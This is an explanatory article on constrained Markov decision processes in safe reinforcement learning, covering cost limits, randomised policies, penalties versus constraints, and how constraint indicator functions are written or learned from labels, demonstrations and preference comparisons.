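# Constrained Markov decision processes and constraint indicator functions in safe reinforcement learning

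## What a constrained Markov decision process is

A constrained Markov decision process (CMDP) is a mathematical model of a decision problem in which an agent tries to earn as much reward as it can while keeping one or more costs within fixed limits. The model comes from operations research, the study of how to run factories, queues and networks well. It is now the usual way to state a safety requirement in reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which an agent learns by trial and error from a numerical reward. For example, a warehouse robot might earn reward for each parcel it delivers and incur a cost for each bump into a shelf. Solving the CMDP means finding the behaviour that delivers the most parcels while keeping the expected number of bumps within the limit.

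### States, policies and returns

Without its cost function, a constrained Markov decision process is an ordinary Markov decision process (MDP), a model that mathematicians have studied since the 1950s. Feinberg and Shwartz, in *Handbook of Markov Decision Processes*, describe an MDP as a random system that a decision-maker can influence as it changes over time.

At each step the system is in some *state*, which includes everything about the present situation that affects what happens next, such as the robot's position and speed and the locations of the shelves. An *observation* is the data from the agent's sensors, such as a camera image, and may leave out part of the state. When the agent takes an *action* a in state s, the system moves at random to a new state. The *transition probability* P(s′ | s, a) is the chance that the new state is s′. "Markov" refers to the assumption that these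 probabilities depend only on the current state and action, not on how the agent got there.

A *policy* is the agent's rule for choosing actions. A deterministic policy always picks the same action in a given state, while a randomised policy assigns each action a probability and draws one accordingly. This difference matters much more in a constrained MDP than in an ordinary one.

Each step also yields a reward, and the *return* is the sum of the rewards over a run. The system and the policy may both involve chance, so the same policy can produce different returns on different runs. The usual goal is therefore to maximise the expected return, which is the average over all possible runs. The *horizon* is the number of steps that an episode lasts or a plan covers. When the horizon is infinite, the sum of rewards could grow without bound. The standard remedy is to multiply a reward t steps ahead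 by γ to the power t, where γ is a *discount* factor between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.99, a reward 100 steps ahead counts for about 37% of its original value.

### Adding a cost and a limit

Kushwaha, Ravish and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs*, give the usual definition. A CMDP is an MDP with a second function beside the reward, the cost function, and a number d, the cost limit. The agent adds up costs exactly as it adds up rewards. Write r₀, r₁, r₂ and so on for the rewards along a run, c₀, c₁, c₂ for the costs, and E for the average over runs under the policy π. Then

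R(π) = E[r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …]

C(π) = E[c₀ + γc₁ + γ²c₂ + …]

and the problem is to

maximise R(π) over all policies π, subject to C(π) ≤ d.

A policy that respects the limit is *feasible*, and the solution is the feasible policy with the highest expected return. A policy whose expected cost is above d is excluded, however high its return. There may be several costs, each with its own limit. In safety work, the cost is very often a constraint indicator function, which returns 1 in states the user has forbidden and 0 elsewhere.

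An early constrained Markov decision problem appears in Cyrus Derman's *Optimal Replacement and Maintenance Under Markovian Deterioration with Probability Bounds on Failure* (1963), which concerns a system that an inspector examines at intervals and then repairs, replaces or leaves alone. Derman looked for the rule that maximises the expected time between replacements while keeping the probabilities of replacement through certain undesirable conditions under prescribed bounds. A safe reinforcement learning problem has the same form, with collisions in place of machine wear. Kallenberg's *Derman's book as inspiration* (2012) traces the general study of MDPs with additional constraints to a chapter of Derman's 1970 book. The standard source today is Altman's *Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (1999), which treats a single controller with several objectives, such as short delays, few losses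 and high throughput, and minimises one cost while keeping the others under limits. Researchers in safe reinforcement learning have kept this formulation nearly unchanged. For example, *SGPC* (November 2026), a paper on a new training method, opens with the same cost function and the same limit.

### Two routes across a yard

Suppose an agent has to cross a yard. The short route earns a reward of 10 but takes the agent into a hazard with probability 0.1. The long route earns 6 and avoids the hazard. Let the cost of a run be 1 if the agent enters the hazard and 0 otherwise, with no discounting. The expected cost of a policy is then its violation probability, the chance of at least one violation within the horizon. The user limits this probability to 0.05.

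An agent that must always do the same thing has no real choice. Always taking the short route means a violation probability of 0.1, twice the limit, so it has to take the long route and earn 6. But the definition allows randomised policies. Let p be the probability of taking the short route. The expected return is

10p + 6(1 − p) = 6 + 4p

and the violation probability is 0.1p. Return rises with p, so the best policy raises p until it meets the limit, which happens at 0.1p = 0.05, or p = 0.5. The agent tosses a fair coin, takes each route half the time, and earns 8 on average at a risk of exactly 0.05.

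Over 1,000 runs, the agent takes the short route about 500 times and enters the hazard about 50 times, which is 5% of all runs. After the coin flip, however, the risk for that run is either 10% on the short route or zero on the long one, so anyone standing in the yard during a short-route run faces twice the 5% limit. A user who meant that no run should carry more than a 5% risk needs a different constraint. Under that constraint, the agent must take the long route, for a return of 6. The extra return of 2 from flipping the coin comes entirely from averaging safe runs with risky ones.

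When costs can accumulate within an episode, the same averaging hides the bad ones, because a limit on the mean cost does not limit the spread around it. In *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail*, Tetteh and Fleming (2026) describe a hypothetical policy with no cost in 90 of 100 episodes and a cost of 100 in each of the other ten. Its mean cost is 10, which satisfies a limit of 25, but one episode in ten has a cost of four times the limit. They found the same pattern in agents trained with Constrained Policy Optimization on a simulated navigation task with hazards. The mean cost was 19 against a limit of 25, but the worst tenth of episodes averaged 139. Those policies also barely did the task, with a return of 2.9, compared with about 25 for three less cautious algorithms. These figures come from only three training runs, but the hypothetical example does not depend on them.

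Randomising is a general feature of CMDPs. Peter Kolesar encountered it in 1960s work on maintenance planning, *Randomized Replacement Rules which Maximize the Expected Cycle Length of Equipment*. He bounded the probability that a machine fails in service and showed that, for equipment that ages, the best rule replaces the machine at a certain level of wear, with some randomisation. Feinberg and Shwartz proved in *Constrained Discounted Dynamic Programming* (1996) that a problem with M constraints, if it has any feasible policy, has an optimal one that needs at most M more actions than a deterministic policy. With one constraint, the agent therefore needs to randomise between two actions at no more than one point.

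The best policy in a constrained MDP can also depend on where the agent is likely to start. An ordinary MDP with finitely many states and actions has a single deterministic policy that is best from every starting state. *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* (2020), a blog post by the reinforcement learning researcher Csaba Szepesvári, gives a two-state example in which this fails. In the left state, the agent can stay, which scores 0 on both reward and a second measure, or move right, which scores 1 on reward but −1 on the second measure. In the right state, it always scores 1 on both. Only the first step counts, and the second measure must average at least zero across runs. Runs that start on the right raise that average, so some runs that start on the left can move right without breaking the constraint. If 80% of runs start on the left, the best policy is to stay there with probability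 0.75. If every run starts on the left, the agent must always stay.

Szepesvári also explains why engineers may refuse to randomise. If a random draw decides what a customer sees or how a car drives, it is hard to explain afterwards why the system did what it did. But giving up randomising means losing 2 out of 8 in the yard example. In general, even checking whether any deterministic policy meets the limits is NP-hard, which means that no known method does it efficiently on all large problems.

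### Why a limit and not a penalty

In *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019), Ray, Achiam and Amodei of OpenAI gave the best-known argument in reinforcement learning for using constraints instead of subtracting a penalty from the reward whenever the agent does something unsafe. They proposed constrained reinforcement learning as the standard formalism for safe exploration, the problem of learning by trial and error without dangerous errors. Their central point is that a designer has no way to translate a safety requirement into the right penalty weight and check it before training. The agent learns unsafe behaviour if the weight is too low and may learn nothing if it is too high.

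In the yard example, a small change in the penalty can reverse the agent's behavior. If the designer penalizes the agent by w for entering the hazard, the short route is worth 10 − 0.1w and the long route is still worth 6, so the two are equal at w = 40. At a penalty of 39, the agent always takes the short route and runs double the permitted risk, while at 41 it always takes the long route and gives up a quarter of the achievable return. At exactly 40, every mixture of the two routes scores 6, including always taking the short route, so the agent has no incentive to choose the even split. The designer can calculate the figure of 40 here because the risk and the two rewards are given, but in a real task these have to be learned during training.

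OpenAI gave a plain-language version with *Safety Gym* (2019), a set of simulated environments for testing constrained agents. In the example, a self-driving car earns money for each trip and pays a fine for each collision. If the fine is fixed and fares are high enough, reckless driving can be profitable. Under a constraint, the designer picks an acceptable collision rate, and training adjusts the fine until the car meets it. The designer still has to choose a number, but a regulator or a passenger can understand a collision rate, and anyone with the car's records can check it.

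Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025), in *Position*, extend the argument to deep learning at large. In one of their examples the requirement is that a neural network use at most half of its parameters, and a search over penalty weights takes seven training runs to get there, where a constrained method can do it in one. They also make a point about accountability that seems to me-

rit more weight than the saving in computer time. Raising a limit from 0.05 to 0.1 is a visible decision to accept more risk. Lowering a penalty from 41 to 39 has the same effect or worse, as in the yard, and can pass for routine tuning. They do not want constraints everywhere. Where a quantity is a soft preference, with no level that the system must meet, they accept that a penalty may suit it better.

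Ray and colleagues' second argument was that a fixed penalty does nothing to keep the agent safe while it is learning, even if it eventually leads to a safe policy. The definition of a CMDP doesn't ensure safety during learning either. It restricts which policies count as solutions, but an agent can break the limit many times before it reaches one. Ray and colleagues themselves note that the framework does not describe how to attain safe exploration, so any safety during learning has to come from the training algorithm.

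Critics' more basic objection is that constraints may only move the problem, because somebody still has to write the cost function, and a mistake there is as dangerous as a mistake in the reward. If the long route has a hazard that the user forgot to list, the agent can satisfy the limit of 0.05 and still do harm. Ray and colleagues reply that designers can learn cost functions from human judgements, as they do reward functions, and that a rule such as not striking people should carry over between tasks far better than a reward for assembling a particular product. They offer the claim about transfer as a conjecture and do not test it in their experiments. It is plausible, though, and it gives a reason to keep the cost and reward functions separate even when both are imperfect.

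### Learning with and without a model

The yard problem was easy to solve because the problem statement included the risk of 0.1. Kushwaha and colleagues explain that a linear program can compute the best policy when the transition probabilities are known and there are few states. A reinforcement learning agent usually starts without those probabilities, and it can make up for that in two ways.

A model-free agent acts, records the rewards and costs that follow, and shifts its policy towards actions that have turned out well, without predicting the next state. It learns that the short route is dangerous by entering the hazard, which may take many runs. The chance of 20 short-route runs without a single violation is 0.9 to the power 20, or about 12%, and after such a streak the agent would estimate the risk as zero from its own records.

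A model-based agent learns a dynamics model, which predicts the next state from the current state and action. The agent can use this model to test a sequence of actions before taking any of them, and reject a plan that leads into the hazard. This is especially useful where violations do serious harm. In Safety Gym, the simulator returns the cost of every step the agent actually takes, but the dynamics model predicts the next state without its cost. The planner therefore has to determine whether each predicted state is forbidden, which requires the user's constraint in a form that can be applied to states nobody has visited.

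## Writing a state constraint as an indicator function

To write a constraint indicator function, the user works out which states the rule forbids, then writes a test that returns 1 for those states and 0 for all others.

### From a rule to a set of states

Take the rule "do not touch the obstacle". Suppose a round robot with a radius of 0.1 metres moves about a flat floor, and the obstacle is a round post with a radius of 0.3 metres at the point (2, 1). The two touch when their centres are 0.4 metres apart. If the state s includes the robot's position (x, y), the forbidden set F therefore contains every state in which

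(x − 2)² + (y − 1)² ≤ 0.16

and the indicator is

C(s) = 1 if s is in F, and C(s) = 0 otherwise.

When the robot is at (2.4, 1), the left side is 0.16 and the indicator returns 1. At (2.5, 1), the left side is 0.25 and the indicator returns 0. The formula also works for states that could never occur, such as one in which a faulty prediction places the robot halfway inside the post.

Indicators are easy to combine. If there is a second post, the robot violates the constraint when either indicator is 1, so the joint indicator is the larger of the two values. For a conditional rule, such as "no faster than 1 metre per second within 2 metres of a person", the user multiplies an indicator for exceeding the speed limit by an indicator for being within 2 metres. This works only if the state includes the robot's speed and the person's position.

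Sometimes it is easier to describe what the agent may do than to list what it may not do. In *Safety Augmented Value Estimation from Demonstrations (SAVED)*, Thananjeyan, Balakrishna and colleagues (2019) trained a surgical robot to tie a knot faster than in the demonstrations. Their constraint kept the arm within 1 centimetre of the demonstrated paths. This ruled out many positions that were probably harmless, but nobody had to list the ways the motion could go wrong.

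Everyday words are rarely precise, so the user has to choose an exact cut-off. In *Recovery RL* (Thananjeyan, Balakrishna and colleagues, 2020), a simulated gripper has to lift a red block out of a group without toppling any of the blocks. The program counts a block as toppled once it tilts by at least 15 degrees. A block at 14 degrees and still falling scores 0, while one that reaches 15 degrees and rocks back upright scores 1. Another team could reasonably have chosen 10 or 20 degrees.

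### How programs compute the value

A simulator stores the position of every object, so the check is mostly geometry. The Safety Gym environments of Ray and colleagues contain five kinds of things to avoid, and each cost is an indicator by default. Hazards are circles on the floor with no physical substance, and the agent incurs a cost for entering one. Vases are small, fragile blocks that the agent should not touch or move. The other three are rigid pillars, moving objects called gremlins, and buttons that the agent should not press unless they are the current goal.

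Safety Gym's default settings, in the source file *engine.py*, give each hazard a radius of 0.3, so the check is whether the robot is inside a circle of that size. For vases, the settings ignore speeds below 0.0001 metres per second and displacements below a millimetre. Without these thresholds, an untouched vase could register as moving, because the physics engine treats contacts as slightly soft and the vase sinks a little into the floor, by an amount that is hard to calculate.

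Safety Gym reports a separate cost for each kind of object as well as a combined one. The source code of ALF, a reinforcement learning library, lists seven separate signals, three of them for vases (contact, displacement and velocity). According to the same code, Safety Gym outputs a signal only when the corresponding event has happened, so a program that reads these signals has to treat a missing entry as 0.

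The forbidden region can move. *GUARD* (Zhao, Sun and colleagues, 2023) extends Safety Gym with "ghosts", dangerous areas that drift towards the robot, and computes their cost by the same rule as for hazards. The same indicator works as long as the state includes the ghost's current position, but the task becomes much harder. When Zhao and colleagues replaced eight hazards with eight ghosts, an agent trained without any constraint incurred a higher cost with every type of robot they compared.

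On a physical robot, the program has to work from sensor data. In *LS3*, Wilcox, Balakrishna and colleagues (2021) had a surgical robot guide a red cable to a green target without letting the cable or the arm hit a blue obstacle. They checked for the goal and the obstacle by colour masking, or picking out the pixels of a given colour in the camera image. A program can then compare where the red and blue pixels lie. The robot's commands moved the cable in only two directions, so overlap in the image was a reasonable stand-in for contact. If the robot could have lifted the cable over the obstacle, the two might have overlapped in the image without touching.

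The colour check also needs an actual image. LS3 plans with latent states, which are compact vectors that a neural network produces from images, and a predicted latent state has no pixels to mask. Wilcox and colleagues therefore assume that the program can evaluate the constraint on the current state, and they allow it to use an approximation for planning. Their simulated pushing task has a simpler constraint, that the robot must not push a block off the table, but the planner still has to estimate from a predicted latent state whether a block will have fallen.

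### Why the value is only 0 or 1

A CMDP allows any number as a cost, so the user could give states a shaped cost, which grades them by how dangerous they are. In Recovery RL, Thananjeyan and colleagues use only binary indicators because these are "easier to provide than shaped costs". To provide an indicator, the user of the robot in the first example only has to say which states are forbidden. For a shaped cost, they would have to decide how much worse it is to pass the post at 1 centimetre than at 5, and how both compare with hitting it.

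Low and Kumar (2024), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Learned Non-Markovian Safety Constraints*, consider choosing the numerical values an especially difficult part of specifying a safety cost. They also argue that a person or a program can recognise an unsafe pattern more easily than an expert can demonstrate the right behaviour. Their method therefore requires only a safe or unsafe label.

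Binary costs also suit Recovery RL because its episodes end at the first violation, so there is no second violation to compare with the first. The drawback is that the indicator stays at 0 until the robot is already in a forbidden state, so the method has to learn a separate estimate of future risk.

### Opposite sign conventions

Nothing in the mathematics dictates that 1 should mean danger, and papers by overlapping groups of researchers use opposite conventions.

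| Work | Meaning of the value 1 |
|---|---|
| Thananjeyan and colleagues, SAVED | The state satisfies the constraint |
| Thananjeyan and colleagues, Recovery RL | The state violates the constraint |
| Wilcox and colleagues, definition in LS3 | The state satisfies the constraint |
| Wilcox and colleagues, trained classifier in LS3 | The state violates the constraint (the output is a probability) |
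| Low and Kumar | The stretch of behaviour is safe |
| Ray and colleagues, Safety Gym | The agent has done something unsafe |

LS3 is the most confusing case, because it uses both conventions. Wilcox and colleagues define the indicator as showing whether a state satisfies the constraints, and describe this as consistent with Recovery RL, where a 1 means a violation. They then train a classifier that outputs the probability of a violation. The algorithm is coherent, since the planner keeps that probability below a limit. But a reader who codes the indicator from the definition and the planner from the later formula will reverse the constraint.

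The violation indicator is 1 minus the satisfaction indicator. Forgetting this subtraction when converting between the two conventions can make the agent take the more dangerous route. In the yard example, the short route leads into the hazard with probability 0.1 and the long route never does. Suppose a programmer supplies an indicator that is 1 for a safe run, and the solver treats it as a cost with a limit of 0.05. The long route then has an expected cost of 1 and the short route 0.9. No policy meets the limit, and a solver that falls back on the lowest expected cost will send the agent down the short route every time.

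The meaning of 1 also determines how to combine values over time. When 1 means a violation, a run violates the constraint if its largest value is 1. When 1 means safe, a run is safe only if its smallest value is 1.

### What one bit about one state leaves out

An indicator doesn't measure severity, so a robot that brushes against a vase and one that smashes it both score 1. One fix is to return to graded costs where the grades are easy to justify. If a Safety Gym user turns off the setting that forces costs to 0 or 1, the defaults in *engine.py* assign a cost of 1 for each step of contact with a vase, plus 1 for each metre per second of the vase's speed. A step in which the robot nudges a vase along at 0.1 metres per second then has a cost of 1.1, and one in which it sends the vase off at 2 metres per second has a cost of 3.

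The other fix is to use several indicators, each with its own limit, so that the user can set a stricter limit for harm to people than for damage to vases. Safety Gym provides separate signals for this, but in their experiments Ray and colleagues merged them into one cost, which is 1 if anything unsafe happens in a step. Under a merged limit, an agent can use up its whole allowance on the kind of violation that earns it the most reward. Hitting a vase while standing in a hazard also gives a cost of 1, the same as doing either alone.

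The indicator also doesn't measure distance to danger. The one for the post returns 0 whether the robot is a millimetre away or on the other side of the room. The usual remedy is to add a margin by forbidding a larger region than the one that does harm. The Safety Gym settings include a margin for gremlins, with a cost for coming within 0.2 of them. But widening a hazard's radius from 0.3 to 0.4 increases its area by 78%, and may close a gap that the robot could have used safely. A gentler version keeps the original indicator with its strict limit and adds a second indicator, with a looser limit, for the margin.

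Some rules depend on what happened earlier. In one set of tasks, Low and Kumar forbid the agent to be outside a safety zone for more than 15% of the last 20 steps, so a fourth step outside is a violation. Two agents could be at the same spot just outside the zone, moving at the same speed, when one has just left the zone for the first time and the other has already spent three of the previous 19 steps outside. Only the second is in violation, but an indicator that depends only on position and speed returns the same value for both.

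Adding memory to the state fixes this. If the state also records whether the agent was inside the zone at each of the previous 19 steps, the rule becomes an ordinary indicator again. But 19 yes-or-no entries have 524,288 possible combinations, and each can occur with every position and speed. Low and Kumar impose a rule about average speed over 50 steps on a simulated walking robot, and checking it requires the 49 previous speeds. They therefore use a recurrent neural network, which processes the steps in order and compresses the history into a fixed-size vector.

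They also give this vector to the policy, because how careful the agent should be depends on how much of its allowance it has used. To test whether this matters, they trained a second version of the policy without the vector. Their target was for 90% of runs to obey the true rule from start to finish. The version with the vector did better on two tasks with walking or hopping robots and one in which a car drives in circles. The version without it still did fairly well on most tasks. Low and Kumar suggest that the current state often contains some information about the past, which would mean that a designer can sometimes train the policy without the vector with little loss in performance.

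Finally, the agent's sensors may not provide the information needed to tell whether a state violates the constraint. According to the *Objects* page of Safety-Gymnasium, the successor to Safety Gym, the agent perceives objects only through simulated lidar, a distance sensor, and has no global view of the scene. In the documented navigation task, it receives 16 lidar readings for hazards and 16 for vases, while the simulator has the exact positions. If two scenes produce the same readings but only one violates the constraint, no function of the readings can classify both correctly.

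Speed is a common example, because a photograph of a moving robot arm can look the same as one of a stationary arm. In LS3's simulated reaching task, Wilcox and colleagues gave the algorithms several consecutive frames because a single frame does not show velocity. As with constraints that depend on history, this adds memory to the state, here in the form of past images. If past observations would not help, the user needs another sensor or has to forbid every situation that the readings cannot distinguish from a dangerous one.

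A hazard that the camera cannot see is easier to handle if it stays in one place. In a second experiment on a physical robot, Thananjeyan and colleagues forbade the arm to enter a fixed zone, invisible to the camera, in the middle of the workspace, so the arm's position was enough to determine whether the arm was inside. They note that the cables driving the robot's joints can make its position readings slightly wrong, an error they chose to ignore. Even with an exact formula, a zone check that relies on these readings will have the same error at the zone's boundary.

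### A crossing that goes unrecorded

An indicator can be correct for every state it receives and still miss a violation, because a program checks it only at certain moments. Suppose a robot must not cross a barrier that extends from x = 1.00 to x = 1.05 metres, and the simulator treats the barrier as a forbidden zone, not a solid object. If the robot moves at 2 metres per second and the program checks the indicator every 0.1 seconds, the robot covers 0.2 metres between checks and can cross the barrier undetected.

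If the robot is at x = 0.90 at one check and x = 1.10 at the next, the indicator is 0 both times. The recorded cost is therefore zero, even though the robot has gone through the barrier.

The program detects a crossing only if a check occurs while the robot is inside the barrier. If the robot's starting point is random, this happens in 0.05 / 0.2, or 25%, of crossings. An agent that crosses once in 16% of its runs would therefore have a recorded violation rate of 4% and appear to satisfy a 5% limit. At 4 metres per second, the program detects only 12.5% of crossings, so an agent can halve its recorded cost by driving through the barrier twice as fast, and training on that cost could teach it to do so.

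Checking more often solves the problem. The program catches every crossing if the robot travels no farther between checks than the barrier's thickness, which at 2 metres per second means a check every 0.025 seconds. By default, Safety Gym runs ten physics steps for each agent step. Checking after every physics step would record the robot's position every 2 centimetres and detect it inside the barrier at least twice. The finer simulation doesn't help if the program checks only after the tenth step.

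The user could instead test whether the straight line between two successive positions passes through the barrier. This test requires the previous position, so it is another case of adding memory to the state, and it assumes the robot moves in a nearly straight line between checks. Alternatively, the user could define the barrier as 20 centimetres thick in the indicator function, which guarantees a recorded violation at 2 metres per second but also penalises a robot that stops 7 centimetres short of the real barrier.

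In a simulator, this error affects solid obstacles less, because the physics engine stops the robot. In GUARD, Zhao and colleagues distinguish such obstacles from "trespassable" constraints, which a robot can break without any effect on its motion. A planner that uses a learned dynamics model lacks this protection, since the model may predict a position on the far side of a solid wall.

### Whether constraints only move the problem

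These difficulties support the objection that constraints only move the specification problem from the reward to the cost. Ray and colleagues note that a hand-written specification can fail by omitting some unsafe behaviour or by accidentally rewarding harm. The barrier is an example of the second failure, since it favours a faster crossing. Safety Gym's navigation task can illustrate the first. At its first difficulty level, as Safety-Gymnasium documents it, the eight hazards carry a cost but the one vase does not. The designers left out the vase's cost on purpose to make the level easier, but an agent could knock the vase over in every run and still have a perfect safety record. Low and Kumar agree with the objection and see no reason why designing a safety cost should be easier than designing a reward.

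Ray and colleagues reply that designers can learn costs from human judgements and reuse them across tasks. They also conjecture that dividing a specification into things to do and things not to do gives a learning algorithm useful structure. An algorithm that can rely on such structure has fewer possibilities to search, so it tends to need less data.

For indicators, the reply seems about half right. A user who writes a 0/1 function has no magnitudes to get wrong, and anyone can audit it by looking at a sample of states and saying which should be forbidden. Judging whether a state's reward should be 3 or 4 is much harder. But the audit finds errors only in states that somebody thought to include, so it offers little protection against an omission like the forgotten vase.

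The reply also depends on being able to learn an indicator from examples, and in some tasks there is no alternative. For the main experiment on their surgical robot, Thananjeyan and colleagues had no formula for a collision, so they trained a neural network to recognise collisions from the robot's readings and joint positions, and used its output as the label.

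## Learning the indicator when it cannot be written down

A constraint classifier is an indicator learned from examples. It takes a state and returns the estimated probability that the state violates the constraint. The examples may be labelled states, demonstrations by an expert who obeys the constraint, or people's judgements about which of two runs is safer.

### Labelled violations

Suppose someone has marked 10,000 states as violations or non-violations. Training adjusts the weights of a neural network to reduce the cross-entropy loss, the negative logarithm of the probability the network gives to the correct label. A true violation adds 0.11 to the loss if the network gives it a 0.9 probability of being a violation, and 2.30 if the network gives it a probability of 0.1, so confident mistakes add the most to the loss.

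The training data must include violations, and a careful agent produces few of them. Low and Kumar collect violations by first training an agent without constraints and recording everything it does. A program then labels segments of these runs as safe or unsafe, using a rule hidden from the classifier. This is easy in a simulator, but on a physical robot each positive example requires an actual accident. The classifier is also trained on states visited by a reckless agent, which may differ from the states it later has to classify for a careful one.

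A label on a segment doesn't identify which step was unsafe. Low and Kumar's network therefore outputs a probability of safety for each step and multiplies these to get the probability for the segment. Twenty steps at 0.999 give 0.98, but if one of them drops to 0.05, the product falls to 0.049. The network can therefore fit an "unsafe" label by lowering the probability at a single step, and comparing many segments identifies which step that should be.

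Choosing what to label is useful when labels are hard to obtain. *Interactively Learning Preference Constraints in Linear Bandits* (Lindner, Tschiatschek and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a car manufacturer choosing among driving controllers. The manufacturer can compute each controller's travel time but must ask human passengers whether it feels safe. The paper's algorithm asks only about controllers that might still be the best acceptable one. It skips those already clearly acceptable or unacceptable, and those slower than a controller already known to be acceptable. The number of questions needed for a controller grows with the inverse square of its distance from the safety limit, so halving the distance roughly quadruples the number.

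Lindner and colleagues also provide some evidence for Ray and colleagues' conjecture that constraints carry over between tasks better than rewards do. In a driving simulation, they encoded the same rules once as a penalty and once as a constraint, then blocked the road with three vehicles. The penalised controller tried to keep up its speed by driving through the gap between the vehicles, while the constrained one stopped. When they changed the task to pulling over, the penalty was so strong that the penalised controller failed, but the constrained one succeeded without retuning.

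### Demonstrations that pass up reward

Sometimes nobody can state the rule, but experts follow it. *Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Anwar, Malik et al., 2021) illustrates this with a cartoon of two bridges. The lower bridge is the quicker way to the goal, but the expert takes the upper one because there is a lion on the lower one. An observer who has never seen the lion can infer that something is wrong with the lower bridge, because the expert gave up reward to avoid it.

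To turn this into a calculation, they assume that the reward function is known and that the expert chooses among permitted runs with a probability that rises with reward. If F is the set of forbidden states and actions, the probability of a run τ is

P(τ | F) = exp(β r(τ)) / Z if τ avoids F, and 0 otherwise,

where r(τ) is the run's total reward and Z is the sum of exp(β r) over all runs that avoid F. The number β describes how closely the expert follows the reward, from random behaviour at 0 to perfect optimisation as β grows. The likelihood of a set of demonstrations is the product of their probabilities, and the method looks for the F that makes it largest. Forbidding something that an expert did reduces the likelihood to zero. Forbidding anything else makes Z smaller, which makes every demonstration more probable.

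In one version of the yard, the short route always earns 10 and the long route always earns 6. With β = 1, an expert takes the long route with probability e⁶ / (e¹⁰ + e⁶), or about 0.018, if nothing is forbidden, and with probability 1 if the short route is forbidden. A single demonstration of the long route is therefore 56 times as likely if the short route is forbidden, and two demonstrations are about 3,000 times as likely.

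With continuous states there are too many possible sets F to compare one by one, so Anwar and colleagues train a neural network, ζ. Its output is close to 1 for a permitted state and action and close to 0 for a forbidden one, so the violation probability in the convention used here is 1 − ζ. The value of ζ for a whole run is the product over its steps. Training then alternates between an agent and the classifier:

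1. The agent learns to earn as much reward as it can while keeping its expected value of 1 − ζ below a very small limit. The limit cannot be exactly 0, because the network's output never quite reaches 1 and no policy would qualify.
2. The program compares the agent's runs with the demonstrations. It changes the network's weights to raise log ζ on the demonstrations and lower it on the agent's runs.

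Where the agent and the expert do the same thing, the two changes to ζ cancel. ζ ends up low in states that the agent enters for the reward and the expert avoids. Because retraining the agent is slow, the method uses each batch of the agent's runs for several classifier updates, weighting the runs to correct for their being out of date.

With few demonstrations, a flexible network could forbid everything the experts did not happen to do. Anwar and colleagues therefore add a regulariser, a term that discourages needless constraints:

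−δ × (sum of |1 − ζ(τ)| over the demonstrations and the agent's runs),

where δ is a constant between 0 and 1. Since training maximises the total, it forbids a run only if this improves the likelihood by enough to make up for the deduction.

The experiments used two simulated robots, one whose state has 18 numbers and a four-legged "Ant" whose state has 113. Both move backwards more easily than forwards, and the hidden rule forbade them to go more than 3 units back. The agents learned to match the expert's reward and obey the rule. A rival method adapted from imitation learning also did both, but a plain classifier trained once to tell expert runs from unconstrained runs did much worse.

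The methods differed more when Anwar and colleagues reused the constraints learned from the Ant on a different robot with a different task, and on an Ant with two disabled legs. Only the constraint from their own method let the new agents reach expert-level reward. Agents under the other two constraints had no violations but earned less than an agent that ignored the rule. This suggests that those two constraints forbade far too much, so a violation count of zero is weak evidence that a learned indicator is right.

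### What demonstrations cannot settle

Suppose there is also a third route to the yard, a muddy detour that earns 1, and the expert never takes it. With only the short route forbidden, the probability of a long-route demonstration is e⁶ / (e⁶ + e¹), or 0.993. Forbidding the detour as well raises this to 1. Ten such demonstrations are only 1.07 times as likely if the detour is forbidden as if it is allowed, so they provide almost no evidence about the constraint. The expert has no reason to take a route that earns so little, even if it is allowed.

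The regulariser helps little because it applies only to runs by the expert or the agent, and hardly any of those use the detour. The network's output there depends mostly on how it generalises from other states. This makes no difference while the task stays the same, since an agent that maximises reward will avoid the detour anyway. If a new task gives a reward of 20 for a delivery on the detour, the agent will go there, and the learned indicator could wrongly mark it as allowed or as forbidden.

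The transfer tests partly avoided this difficulty. Anwar and colleagues put the forbidden region where the robots would otherwise have gone, so the demonstrations contained strong evidence about it. The data would not have revealed a hazard in a corner that neither robot had reason to visit.

The problem gets worse if the reward is also unknown. The expert in the cartoon might avoid the lower bridge because of a lion or because they prefer the view from the upper one, and a lower reward for the lower bridge explains the demonstrations as well as a constraint does. *Confidence Aware Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2024) says that inverse constrained reinforcement learning differs from ordinary inverse reinforcement learning in assuming the reward is known instead of inferring it. That assumption is reasonable for a race against the clock but less so for a human driver, whose reward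 may include comfort and habit.

One response is to keep every constraint that fits the demonstrations. *Provably Efficient Exploration in Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Yue, Li and Liu, 2024) defines a set of feasible constraints rather than a single one, and studies how the expert's policy and the environment's dynamics affect what can be recovered. Bayesian methods assign a probability to each candidate classifier. Ideally, the probability that the detour is forbidden would stay close to its prior. A designer could then ask a person whether the detour is forbidden, since that one label is more informative than another thousand demonstrations of the long route.

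The formula for P(τ | F) also assumes that actions have predictable results. If the short route led into a hazard only one time in ten, an expert might avoid it because of the risk, and the formula would give the wrong likelihood. *A Comprehensive Survey on Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2024) describes later work on random environments, limited demonstrations and several agents at once.

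### Comparisons between runs

People who cannot demonstrate a task or state its rule may still be able to say which of two runs looks safer. Li, Ruan and Geng (2026), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Preference-based Constraint Inference*, learn a cost from such comparisons, together with a safe or unsafe label for each run. The standard tool is the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952. It gives each run a cost and sets

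P(run 1 is judged safer than run 2) = σ(cost of run 2 − cost of run 1),

where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ). Equal costs give a probability of 0.5, and a difference of 2 gives 0.88. To use the labels, the method imagines a run exactly at the limit and sets its cost to 0. Calling a run unsafe then means judging it worse than this imaginary run, which has probability σ(cost).

Li and colleagues point out that this model learns the order of the runs much better than the size of the costs. Once a dangerous run has a cost 8 above a safe one, the predicted probability is already 0.9997, and a larger gap barely improves the fit. But a CMDP limits the average cost, which depends on size. If nine safe runs have a learned cost of −1 each and one dangerous run has a cost of 8.5, the average is −0.05, which satisfies a limit of 0. If the dangerous run had a cost of 9.5 instead, the average would be +0.05 and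 the policy would violate the limit, even with the same order and labels. In tasks where one collision leads to several more, a few runs have very high true costs, and the learned average is likely to be too low.

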